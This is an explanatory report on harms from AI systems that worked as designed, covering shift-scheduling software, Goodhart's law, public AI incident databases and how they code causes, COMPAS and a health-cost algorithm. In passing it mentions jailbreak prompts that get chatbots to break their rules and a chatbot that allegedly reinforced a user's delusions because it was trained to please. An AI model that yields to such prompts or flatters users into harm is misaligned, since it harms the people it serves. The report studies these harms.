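# Unintended harms from AI systems that worked as designed: what incident records show

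## Harm without malfunction, and the collections that record it

An AI system can cause harm while working exactly as its makers intended, without a fault, an attack or deliberate misuse. The harm falls on something left out of the goal they gave it, such as a user's sleep or a worker's income. Evidence about such harms comes from case studies, company documents, experiments, compulsory reports and public collections of AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system is linked to actual harm.

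Shift scheduling is a simple case. In 2014 Starbucks used software from Kronos to work out which of its 130,000 baristas it needed, in which store and at what hour, from sales patterns and other data. The New York Times' *Working Anything but 9 to 5* (2014) reported that Jannette Navarro, a barista and single mother in San Diego, rarely learned her hours more than three days before the week began. One July weekend, her schedule had her working until 11 p.m. on Friday and starting again at 4 a.m. on Saturday.

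A program that schedules café staff can cause harm in several ways. In a malfunction, the system fails at its own task. It might forecast a quiet Saturday and leave two baristas to serve a crowd. In misuse, a person turns a working system to harmful ends its makers did not intend, as a manager would by using the rota to punish someone for complaining. In an attack, someone might feed the program false sales figures. Harm can also come from normal operation, when the forecast is accurate and the wage bill falls, but staff hours swing from week to week because customer numbers do.

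*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of recorded incidents for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identifies six mechanisms of harm. One of them, "integration harm", is harm from the normal operation of a functional system in a setting that does not suit it. On this reading, the tool at Starbucks prioritized the chain's savings and did not account for the staff's need for predictable schedules and incomes.

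The distinction matters because the remedies differ. The usual fix for a malfunction is to make the system more accurate, but a more accurate forecast of customer numbers would have tied baristas' hours even more closely to demand. Better security would not have helped the baristas either.

The Starbucks evidence, though, consists mostly of press accounts based on interviews with workers, which cannot separate the program's effect from the managers'. The New York Times noted that companies often pay managers according to how efficiently they staff their stores. Managers paid this way have a reason to cut hours with or without the software.

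### Stated objectives, proxy measures and Goodhart's law

Developers have to give an optimising program a stated objective, which is a measurable quantity that they build or train it to raise or lower. For a scheduling program, this might be the cost of staff at a given level of trade. Often the quantity is a proxy measure, one that is easy to measure and stands in for what people really want. For example, a shop owner wants a business that lasts, but the wage bill is easier to measure on any given day.

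In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The proxy and the real goal moved together under the conditions in which somebody first compared them, but optimisation pushes the system into other conditions, where they may no longer do so.

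A hypothetical café pays its staff $15 an hour and spends $1,500 to replace each worker who quits. With a fixed rota, somebody quits every ten weeks. The owner then buys a program that minimises the café's wage bill. Hours become shorter and less regular, so somebody quits every four weeks at first, and every two weeks once the program cuts hours further.

| Rota | Paid hours a week | Wages (what the program minimises) | Average weekly cost of replacing leavers | Total cost to the café |
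|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 200 | $3,000 | $150 | $3,150 |
| Program, light trimming | 180 | $2,700 | $375 | $3,075 |
| Program, hard trimming | 170 | $2,550 | $750 | $3,300 |

Hard trimming gives the program its best score by cutting the wage bill 15 percent, but it leaves the café worse off than the fixed rota did. This is an example of Goodhart's law. An owner who watched only the wage bill would think the program had succeeded.

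With light trimming, the café gains $75 a week, so the proxy still serves the owner's interest, but the staff together lose $300 a week in pay and any chance of planning their evenings. Goodhart's law does not explain that loss, because the measure still matches what the owner wanted. The staff lose out because the calculation never included their interests. An owner who discovers what staff turnover costs has a selfish reason to add it to the objective, but the staff's lost income will probably be left out unless a law or a union forces its inclusion. Real cases often involve both a bad proxy and a conflict of interest, and an account that blames everything on the proxy can miss the conflict.

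Safety engineers knew long before the current wave of AI that accidents can happen without any part breaking. Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at MIT, argued in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and organisations that run it, and that accidents can arise from interactions between components that each meet their specification. A standard example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999. The most likely explanation is that sensors in the legs picked up the jolt of the legs unfolding, the software registered this as touchdown, and it shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

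ISO 21448, a standard for carmakers published in 2022, addresses a related problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise without any fault, because a function is inadequate for the road conditions or because drivers misuse it in foreseeable ways. A typical example is a camera that works to specification but cannot detect objects against a low sun. The designers of both the lander and the car already wanted to avoid a crash, whereas no measure in the scheduling program's objective counted unstable hours as a failure.

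### What "unintended" covers

People call a harm unintended when causing it was not the aim. The term covers side effects that nobody could have foreseen, those that the developer or buyer would have discovered if they had asked the people affected, and those that the company knows about but tolerates because the system is useful to it.

Hoffmann treats intent as a spectrum that runs through negligence to "reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm". Outsiders can seldom see how a company reached its decision, so the study counts doubtful cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. The rule is sensible for coding public reports, but the study can count a harm as unintentional even when managers knew about it and accepted it, because the proof would be in the company's own files.

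How the Starbucks case is classified depends heavily on how intent is defined. Hoffmann classifies the harm as unintentional because Starbucks is unlikely to have deployed the tool in order to cause hardship. The case's entry in the public AI Incident Database, *Kronos Scheduling Algorithm Allegedly Caused Financial Issues for Starbucks Employees*, includes two other classifications. Under an early CSET coding scheme, where the criterion was whether the incident was an accident, intent is listed as "Unclear". A machine classification under an MIT scheme lists it as "Intentional", but the criterion there is whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal.

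There is a good argument for the MIT answer. A program that saves money by matching hours to demand has to vary the hours to produce the saving. The New York Times reported in 2014 that parents, child care providers and policy experts already saw such software as shifting some business uncertainty from corporations to families. But Starbucks may not have intended the hardship that followed.

A harm can also move along the range as people learn about it. Even if Starbucks had overlooked the harm from its scheduling software before, it knew about it after the newspaper report. Within a day, the company had promised to post hours a week ahead and make the software more flexible, according to Marketplace's *Starbucks brews changes to its scheduling algorithm* (2014).

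LanguageLine, a telephone and video interpreting company, changed its scheduling software in 2025. *How algorithms wreaked havoc with these workers' schedules and cut their pay* (Huo, 2026) reported that interpreters' hours became fragmented. LanguageLine attributed the cuts to lower demand, acknowledged that schedules had been "more unpredictable than normal" and said it was adjusting the system. The company may well have meant its interpreters no harm, but the harm was foreseeable after a decade of public experience with scheduling problems. New York's attorney general had investigated 13 large retailers in 2015, and many states and cities had passed laws on minimum scheduling standards.

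### The public collections

Much of what outsiders know about AI harms comes from a few collections compiled mainly from news reports. The people who maintain them disagree about what counts as an incident. Wei and Heim (2025) write in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Their working definition includes near misses as well as harms.

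#### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened to the public in November 2020. It is modeled on aviation, where, according to the AIID, improvements to safety systems and training have cut deaths per passenger mile 81-fold since 1970. Anyone may submit a source, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or doesn't belong in the collection.

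Sean McGregor, who launched the database, described its origins in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a talk at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The database began in 2018 as a spreadsheet, and the word "incidents" was chosen for its name by elimination. "Accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" would have left out intended harms, "hazards" and "threats" did not sound like events, and "crashes" was too specific.

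The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which contains the editors' current rules, defines an incident as an event that implicates an AI system and that allegedly caused harm, or "near harm", to people, their property or the environment. To decide whether a system is implicated, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The system need not be the main cause. Near harm means that something outside the system stopped a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm. For example, it is near harm if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. The guide has a separate category, the "issue", for alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected.

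Harm from normal operation fits this definition. Under the guide, editors should include documented harm whether "accidental, negligent, malicious, or institutionally produced", and the guide lists a harmful ranking or recommendation among the ways a system can be implicated. But it has no name for harm from normal operation. Of its three lenses for analysis, misuse and security plainly do not describe the Starbucks program. The third, failure, covers a system that acts contrary to its intended task or to reasonable expectations. The program carried out its task, so to call it a failure, an editor would have to argue that it acted contrary to the reasonable expectations of baristas.

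The word "event" is a greater obstacle. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) called their definition "eventy" because it requires a specific occasion on which the risk came true. The 2026 guide likewise excludes general trends and usually treats studies of a pattern as issues unless they identify particular cases. Unstable hours have no obvious date, and the Starbucks record, Incident 10 in the database, is dated 14 August 2014, the day the newspaper story appeared.

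The AI Incident Database (AIID) held 1,460 incidents in May 2026, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). McGregor cited 6,173 reports in the same month, a higher figure because one incident may have many sources attached. By mid-November the incident identifiers on the database's home page had reached 1828, but the true count is probably a little lower because editors retire some identifiers when they merge duplicates.

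Growth in the number of incident identifiers is a poor guide to growth in harm. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported 148 new identifiers for May to July and explained that many came from older news, including stories found through a deliberate search of local coverage in Kosovo.

#### The OECD's monitor

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). It uses software for the work that volunteers and editors do at the AIID. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. Language models read a summary of each group that touches on AI and classify it as an incident, a hazard or neither. They then classify the individual articles in the same way, and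 if the results disagree with the group's label, the most common article label replaces it. About 1,000 groups a day enter this process, and the methodology page gives two figures for the daily output, about 10 and about 30.

The definitions come from Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper that OECD member governments approved. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

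- injury or harm to people's health, which includes mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, with financial loss counting as harm to property.

The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event, circumstance or series of events that could plausibly lead to an incident. It classifies near misses as hazards, while the AIID includes near harm in its definition of an incident, so the OECD's definition of "incident" is narrower.

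Malfunction is only one of three ways an incident can arise, so harm from ordinary use also counts. The words "circumstance" and "indirectly" also allow for harms with no single date. A barista's lost wages would qualify as financial harm even if the scheduling program had no fault.

An entry of 14 September 2026 in OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* shows how the definition is applied. It covers the news that Iowa would distribute $126 million from a settlement with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over alleged harm to children's mental health from addictive features. The model labelled this an incident on the grounds that the platforms' recommendation systems had done actual harm in use. On the same day it labelled a study of people's growing dependence on language models a hazard, because the researchers warned of future harm but reported none that had already occurred.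 The Iowa entry also shows that a single entry can represent alleged harm to a great many teenagers, even when the event that prompted it was a spending decision.

Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor in May 2026, a total of 14,530 entries. By mid-September the displayed total had passed 17,000. The AIM is thus roughly ten times the size of the AIID, but the difference is a poor measure of how much harm each has captured. More than a third of the May entries were hazards. The monitor also holds many more duplicates than the AIID, partly because it gathers articles for only four days after an event and may record later coverage as a new event. It also has more composite narratives, which are entries that describe a pattern or many events at once. The two collections draw on much the same news, so their totals cannot be added together.

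#### AIAAIC and the MIT tracker

Charlie Pownall, a British communications specialist, started the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository in 2019. Volunteers help to maintain it, and it holds well over a thousand entries. An early version of its definition described an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. Gradual harm, such as a scheduling program wearing people down over months, fits this definition poorly. But the repository also includes controversies and issues, for which public concern about a particular system can be enough, and it covers simple automated systems that might not count as AI in other collections.

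The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AIID. A language model reads the AIID's raw reports, classifies each incident, rates the severity of the harm across ten categories and lists possible causes. The tracker therefore uses the AIID's definition of an incident, and its size depends on the AIID's, so adding the two totals would count the same events twice. It adds a way to search by kind of harm as well as by cause. The MIT classification on the Starbucks record places the case under "increased inequality and decline in employment quality", a heading that applies whether or not the software malfunctioned.

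## What coding the incident records shows about causes

Incident records can provide evidence about causes once researchers code them, which means reading many records and assigning each one a cause. Hoffmann's CSET study is the most relevant here because one of its categories, integration harm, covers harm from systems that worked as designed.

### Six mechanisms of harm

The study builds on a framework from Hoffmann and Frase's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023). A central part of it is the "chain of harm", the series of events that leads from an AI system's deployment to the harm. A case counts as AI harm only if the system's behaviour is directly linked to what happened to the victim.

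One such chain occurred in an Arkansas Medicaid programme that provided home care for people with disabilities. The programme began using an algorithm to turn answers to a health questionnaire into hours of care. The algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and the programme cut people's hours although many of them were no healthier than the year before. The errors produced wrong calculations for more than 19 percent of beneficiaries. Neither the agency nor the vendor noticed until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

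CSET's annotators applied the framework to more than 200 AIID incidents. Hoffmann looked for recurring patterns in the chains and identified six mechanisms. The first three in the table are intentional and the last three are unintentional.

| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Developers build a system for a harmful purpose | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
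| AI misuse | A user does harm with a system against its developer's intentions | Users of the forum 4chan cloned celebrities' voices to make hateful recordings |
| Attacks on AI systems | An attacker exploits a weakness in the system | Prompts that get a chatbot to break its own rules |
| AI failure | The system errs, malfunctions, degrades or gives biased output | The Arkansas care algorithm |
| Failure of human oversight | The people supervising a system do not catch or overrule its mistakes | Drivers who stop watching the road while a driver-assistance system is on |
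| Integration harm | A working system has harmful side effects in its setting | Amazon's search engine ranked products with vaccine misinformation above accurate ones |

Hoffmann's other examples of integration harm are the Starbucks scheduling program and ShotSpotter, a gunfire detector whose alerts slowed Chicago police's response to emergency calls.

Some harm from systems that worked as designed is coded under other causes. American doctors and pharmacists use a tool called NarxCare, which scores patients for their risk of opioid misuse. Many states require prescribers to consult the programme, and in some states the police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences follow the scores closely, and patients in real pain have trouble getting medication. Hoffmann files this under human oversight because the doctors do not overrule the tool. But frightened doctors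 might undertreat patients even if the scores were as accurate as the vendor could make them, in which case the harm is integration harm.

Harm by design also includes harm from systems that did what their owners wanted. The Korean companies Naver and Coupang allegedly adjusted their search algorithms to favour their own products over those of competing sellers. The software worked, and Hoffmann treats the harm as intentional because the companies allegedly rigged the software. A count of integration harm would therefore leave out some cases in which the system worked as intended.

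### The random sample

The first set of incidents was not randomly selected, and the AIID had grown by more than half since the work began in 2023. Hoffmann therefore tested the six mechanisms on a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failure was by far the most common, with 89 incidents. Its estimated share of the whole database is about 45 percent, with a sampling error of plus or minus seven percentage points.

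In another 48 incidents, someone had used AI to do harm, but it was impossible to tell whether the system was designed for harm or misused. A fake nude image, for instance, might come from an app built for the purpose or from a general image generator that a user had tricked. News reports seldom give enough detail to tell. AIID editor Daniel Atherton told TIME that reports of scams on Facebook or Instagram implicate Meta but leave out which tools the scammers used. This gap matters little for studying harm from normal operation, since someone intended harm in either case.

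The more serious gap is that Hoffmann's text gives no count for integration harm, which appears only in a chart in the appendix. Readers cannot calculate the number by subtracting the other counts from the total, because one incident can have several mechanisms. Hoffmann writes that most incidents arose from unintentional mechanisms. If "most" means more than 100 of the 200, at least 12 incidents involved integration harm or a failure of oversight without any AI failure, but all of these could have been failures of oversight.

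The coding adds uncertainty that is harder to estimate than the sampling error. Hoffmann credits the classification to "author's analysis" and gives no figure for how often a second reader would have chosen the same mechanism. The sample shows that AI failure is common among recorded incidents, but it is much weaker evidence of how common integration harm is in the world, partly because journalists may not report such undramatic cases.

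### Sorting by intent

Two other schemes sort AIID incidents by whether someone intended or expected the outcome. The older one comes from CSET. Of about 100 incidents, annotators labelled 72 accidents, 24 unclear and 4 "deliberate or expected", according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page.

The last label applies whenever the system probably behaved more or less as somebody responsible for it expected, even without malice. A harm from normal operation would therefore belong among the 4, or among the 24 if the evidence was thin, as it was for Starbucks. The small number suggests that such cases were rare in the early database, although the annotators could confirm harm in only 41 incidents.

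The same scheme asks what went wrong inside the system, and its answers leave little room for a system in which nothing did. Annotators could choose among three types of failure, and they could choose more than one:

- specification, where the system's behaviour did not match the true intentions of its designer or operator (45 incidents);
- robustness, where changes in the environment or the inputs made the system unsafe (35);
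- assurance, where people could not adequately monitor or control the system (16).

The coders marked 22 incidents as unknown or unclear. A program that does exactly what its operator intends but harms someone else fits none of the three types. The scheme can record a bad proxy that gives the owner poor results, but it has no label for a conflict of interest between the owner and the people affected.

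The newer scheme belongs to the MIT AI Risk Repository. An older version of its *AI Incident Tracker* page, covering about 1,200 incidents, labeled 51 percent of them intentional. It placed 35 percent in the domain for malicious actors and 22 percent in the domain for system safety, failures and limitations. Of the 426 incidents in the malicious actors domain, 329 concerned fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. For 2025 alone, the share for malicious actors was 57 percent.

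These results do not necessarily contradict Hoffmann's finding that most incidents were unintentional, because the two studies define intent differently. Hoffmann counts doubtful cases as unintentional, while MIT counts any expected outcome as intentional, which can include both a scammer who clones a voice and a café chain whose software cuts hours. The growth of fraud may also have changed the mix of incidents between the two counts. Neither of MIT's categories isolates harm from normal operation, because a working system's expected side effects can be coded as intentional and its unexpected ones as unintentional.

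Another way to look for such harm is to check who suffers it, since side effects often fall on people who don't use the system. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) examined 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound). Most of them harmed people who had not interacted with the system directly. That pattern is consistent with integration harm, but a person shown in a fake nude image also never used the app that made it, so knowing who was harmed is not enough to identify the cause.

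### Technical causes and editorial themes

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents a scheme called GMF, which records a system's goals, its methods and the technical causes of its failure. The goal is nearly always clear from a news report, but the method often isn't and the cause hardly ever is, so annotators work from the goal to the method and then to the cause. For a translation program, they look up earlier incidents with translation programs, infer from those what kind of model this one probably used, and then ask experts how such models tend to fail.

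The expert annotators also marked each label as "known" or "potential" to show how confident they were. In the first batch of 41 incidents, about 12 percent of the database at the time, just over half of the labels were "potential". Annotators assigned an average of 3.8 failure causes to each incident, compared with 1.2 goals. The incidents may really have had that many causes, but annotators may also have listed several plausible explanations because they could not rule any of them out from the reports.

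Reasoning from similar cases can also introduce bias. If annotators infer that a translation program failed in the usual way, and later annotators use that label to interpret the next incident, the usual explanation becomes more common in the data without any new evidence for it. The confidence marks reduce this risk only if people who count the labels take them into account.

GMF also starts from the assumption that something technical failed. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a tension between this assumption and the AIID, which accepts incidents where AI did harm "without technical failings". Its examples include malicious deepfakes and harms to society at large that nobody attributes to a technical fault. The paper's simplest answer is that annotators need not apply GMF to such incidents. Leaving them out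 is sensible for engineers, but it means that a ranking of causes based on GMF cannot show how often working systems do harm. By the time of the paper, 188 of the more than 750 incidents in the database had GMF labels, and 214 had labels from CSET's harm taxonomy.

The AIID's editors sort new entries by theme rather than cause. Atherton divided the 148 entries that the database added in May to July 2026 into ten groups:

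| Theme | Entries |
|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 |
| Political and civic influence operations | 25 |
| Errors in law, policy, journalism and formal records | 19 |
| Robots, vehicles and other physical systems | 18 |
| Synthetic sexual abuse and intimate images | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or interpersonal risks | 11 |
| AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse | 11 |
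| Public-sector power and automated institutional decisions | 8 |
| Pricing, employment and profiling | 5 |

Scams, influence operations and synthetic sexual images account for 64 entries, or 43 percent. The pricing and employment group, the first place to look for another case like Starbucks, has 5. One of them concerns Kalibrate, a fuel-pricing program that allegedly helped Californian petrol stations coordinate higher prices. If the allegation is true, drivers lost money because the software worked as designed. No group covers engagement ranking, which orders content by how likely a user is to click, react, share or keep watching.

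As Atherton warns, the size of each group, like the growth of the whole database, is a poor guide to how often harm occurs. But fraud is also prominent in other batches. The AI Incident Database (2026) described the same pattern in its roundup for February to April and had pointed it out in the previous roundup.

A theme can also include incidents with different mechanisms. The chatbot group includes people who allegedly used ChatGPT to plan attacks, which is misuse, and a man whose delusions GPT-4o allegedly reinforced. The second case might be a failure or the ordinary behaviour of a product trained to please users. Someone would have to investigate each entry to identify its mechanism.

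### How reliable the labels are

A total based on one reader's labels means little if another careful reader would label the same incidents differently. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of this. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read the reports on 10 incidents, without using outside information, and filled in the same classifications as the tracker's language model. They then discussed their differences and agreed on joint answers, which the researchers used to judge eight models.

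The reviewers' agreement on severity, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.31. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The measure weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a rating of 1 against a rating of 4 counts nine times as heavily as a 2 against a 3. By the usual convention, 0.31 is only "fair" agreement. Agreement on the level of risk under the EU's AI Act was 0.56, or "moderate".

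Neither number measures agreement on cause. The researchers tested that separately, with three labels per incident: which entity caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. All eight models matched the reviewers' joint answer clearly more often than the two reviewers had matched each other. This is encouraging for the tracker, but some labels were easier to match than others. The researchers counted exact matches without correcting for chance, and about 98 percent of the incidents in the tracker fall after deployment, so a reader could get almost every timing label right without opening the report. Intent is the label that matters here, and ten judgments are too few to show how reliable it is.

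The wording of the prompt strongly affected how closely the models agreed with the reviewers on EU risk levels. At first, four of the eight models agreed with them less than chance would predict, and the best model reached the human standard only after the researchers clarified the prompt. The share of incidents rated "high risk" under the Act fell from 35 percent on the older version of the tracker's page to 26 percent on the newer one. New incidents, a change in the classifier, or both could explain the drop.

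The two reviewers could agree on every label and still be wrong about the causes, because both read the same news reports. A journalist may never have learned why a system behaved as it did.

Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable to outsiders from facts that nobody can recover. A company may know which model it used but not disclose it. But even the company may not know if a customer modified the system, or if the logs are incomplete or were destroyed. Compulsory reporting would therefore help more with the first problem than the second.

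Causation is also hard to establish because nobody can observe what would have happened without the system. When a system malfunctions, the reader can at least identify a mistake, such as the Arkansas algorithm's incorrect handling of cerebral palsy. When a system works as designed, the reader has to judge whether the victim would have been better off with a different design or no system at all. A news report on a single workplace rarely contains enough information to make that comparison.

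CSET's annotators also disagreed with one another. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced the disagreements but did not eliminate them, in part because annotators brought their own cultural and personal experience to the task. Intangible harms were especially hard to classify because annotators often could not tell whether a harm had definitely occurred or only might have.

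### Systems that do not work

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, offers a competing explanation of such cases. It argues that AI systems in use often do not work, and that scholars, journalists and policymakers pay too little attention to this. People debate whether a system is ethical or has the right values without first asking whether it works or brings any benefit.

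Their taxonomy covers impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment and communication failures, such as a vendor's overstated claims. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) includes a matching taxonomy and warns that people may rely too much on general-purpose systems that do not perform as expected.

If Raji and colleagues are right, some apparent cases of integration harm are failures that nobody checked for. Companies that sell or use a system have an interest in saying it works, and reporters may repeat the claim. Anyone who codes a case as normal operation should therefore have some evidence that the system performed its task.

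Hoffmann's sample partly supports the view of Raji and colleagues, since AI failure was the most common mechanism, but it was absent from 111 of the 200 incidents. Raji and colleagues' evidence cannot show how often failure causes harm, because they drew their taxonomy from 283 cases selected because the technology had failed.

The two studies also code the same case differently. ETS, an American testing organisation, used voice recognition software to find people who had sat an English test on behalf of visa applicants in the UK. Over three years the software flagged 97 percent of the recordings as suspicious. ETS declared a result invalid only if two staff members agreed, which they did for more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled visas and began deportations.

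Raji and colleagues treat this as a design failure. Hoffmann uses it as the leading example of failed human oversight, arguing that the reviewers should have noticed that a 97 percent rate was absurd. Both descriptions are accurate, so a reform aimed only at the developers or only at the reviewers would leave half of the problem in place.

The wider disagreement is partly about what it means for a system to work. Raji and colleagues also count a hospital allocation algorithm as dysfunctional. An engineer might object that the algorithm works if it accurately predicts whatever quantity the hospital chose, while a patient would say it works if the sickest people get care. Under the engineer's definition, the fault is in the choice of target, and a test of predictive accuracy would not find it.

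### COMPAS

The same ambiguity appears in the dispute over COMPAS, a program American courts have used in bail and sentencing decisions. It scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from a 137-question survey. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high risk almost twice as often as white defendants, and wrongly labelled white defendants low risk about twice as often as Black defendants. Hoffmann codes the case as an AI failure, a category that includes biased output.

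Northpointe, the developer, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending regardless of the defendant's race. Both claims can be true, as an invented example with two groups of 300 defendants shows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants who reoffend | 150 | 120 |
| Labelled high risk | 200 | 100 |
| High-risk defendants who reoffend | 120 (60%) | 60 (60%) |
| Labelled low risk | 100 | 200 |
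| Low-risk defendants who reoffend | 30 (30%) | 60 (30%) |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly labelled high risk | 80 of 150 (53%) | 40 of 180 (22%) |
| Reoffenders wrongly labelled low risk | 30 of 150 (20%) | 60 of 120 (50%) |

A high-risk label means a 60 percent chance of reoffending in both groups, and a low-risk label means a 30 percent chance. Yet people in group A who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be labelled high-risk as those in group B. This happens because more people in group A reoffend, so the program labels more of the group high-risk, including more people who will not reoffend. Statisticians have proved that when reoffending rates differ between groups, no imperfect score can give its labels the same meaning in both groups and also have equal false positive and false negative rates across them.

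If COMPAS is meant to give scores that mean the same thing for everyone, it could work as designed and still produce the errors that ProPublica found, and the harm would be a side effect of normal operation. If it is also supposed to make mistakes equally often in each group, it failed. The data cannot settle which standard a court should require.

The scores also depend on what the justice system records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* quotes earlier researchers who suggested that bias in the system may distort the measure of reoffending. It also cites a 2006 study in which a different risk questionnaire wrongly classified 42.7 percent of African Americans and 27.7 percent of white people as high risk. Because a different questionnaire produced a similar gap, a fault specific to COMPAS is a less likely explanation.

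A third complaint, closer to Raji and colleagues' position, is that COMPAS adds little to what a court could work out by hand. The evidence is a 2018 study, the subject of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 40*, in which COMPAS was right about 65 percent of the time and the pooled judgments of untrained people were right 67 percent of the time. Individually those people averaged 62 percent, according to Chicago Booth, and a formula that used only age and the number of past convictions did slightly better than COMPAS.

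The AIID thus has two entries for one program, and their labels differ. CSET's early annotators labelled Incident 40 an accident and a near miss. For Incident 11, which covers the racial disparity, they recorded the type of failure as unknown or unclear, and MIT's model labelled the outcome unintentional. The same model had labelled the Starbucks case intentional, although in both cases the harm may have come from a program doing what its owners asked.

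Hoffmann counts biased output as failure even when the system met its specification, so the 89 failures in the random sample may include other programs like COMPAS. A coder with a different view of what those systems were for could move them to integration harm without any new facts about the incidents.

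## Case reports and audits of systems that met their target

News reports rarely establish whether a system did its job, but a close study of one system sometimes can. Researchers, reporters or courts have closely examined five cases outside social media and chatbots. They range from a health-risk score, with excellent evidence that it met its target, to a gunshot detector whose accuracy is disputed.

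### Health costs as a stand-in for medical need

American hospitals run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are scarce, so hospitals buy software to help choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified the product as Impact Pro, which the insurer UnitedHealth Group sells to hospitals through its Optum division.

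The programme was meant for people with the greatest medical needs. The software's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but its developers trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care in the coming year, using the previous year's insurance claims. It did not use race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered whether to enrol those above the 55th.

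Suppose two patients, Carol and Denise, have the same four chronic illnesses, equally severe. Carol lives near a hospital and sees specialists, and her care costs $12,000 a year. Denise lives an hour from the clinic and loses pay whenever she goes, so her care costs $8,000. The software predicts that each patient's costs will be about the same next year as this year, and the hospital assigns a nurse to anyone with predicted costs above $10,000. Carol gets a nurse and Denise does not. Edith, who has three illnesses and costs of $10,500, also gets one, although Denise is sicker. The next year's bills match the predictions, so anyone who checks the software's accuracy will find no problem.

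The real data had the same pattern. Black and white patients with the same score later had similar costs ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median). But at the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, work and child care, distrust of the health system and doctors' differing perceptions of Black patients. Because of this difference in spending, ranking patients by an accurate forecast of cost necessarily understated Black patients' needs relative to those of white patients.

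The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target.

| Target | Black share of the highest-risk 3 percent | Share of all spending in that group |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of high-risk patients and made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used a measure of how easily a model learns from each group's data. It likewise found that the racial difference among high-risk patients disappeared when the target was chronic conditions instead of cost.

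The study's best-known figure is a larger one, an estimate that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatic enrolments from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the enrolment cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The figure measures the size of the gap, which none of the three new models came close to closing.

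The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients after the researchers contacted it. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new target that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

Doctors had corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. If doctors had picked the sickest patients in each band, the share would have been 26.9 percent.

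In October 2019 New York's regulators told UnitedHealth to either show that its cost-prediction algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it. The company replied that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". It also called the algorithm "just one of many data elements", according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The company could be right on both points without addressing the complaint that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

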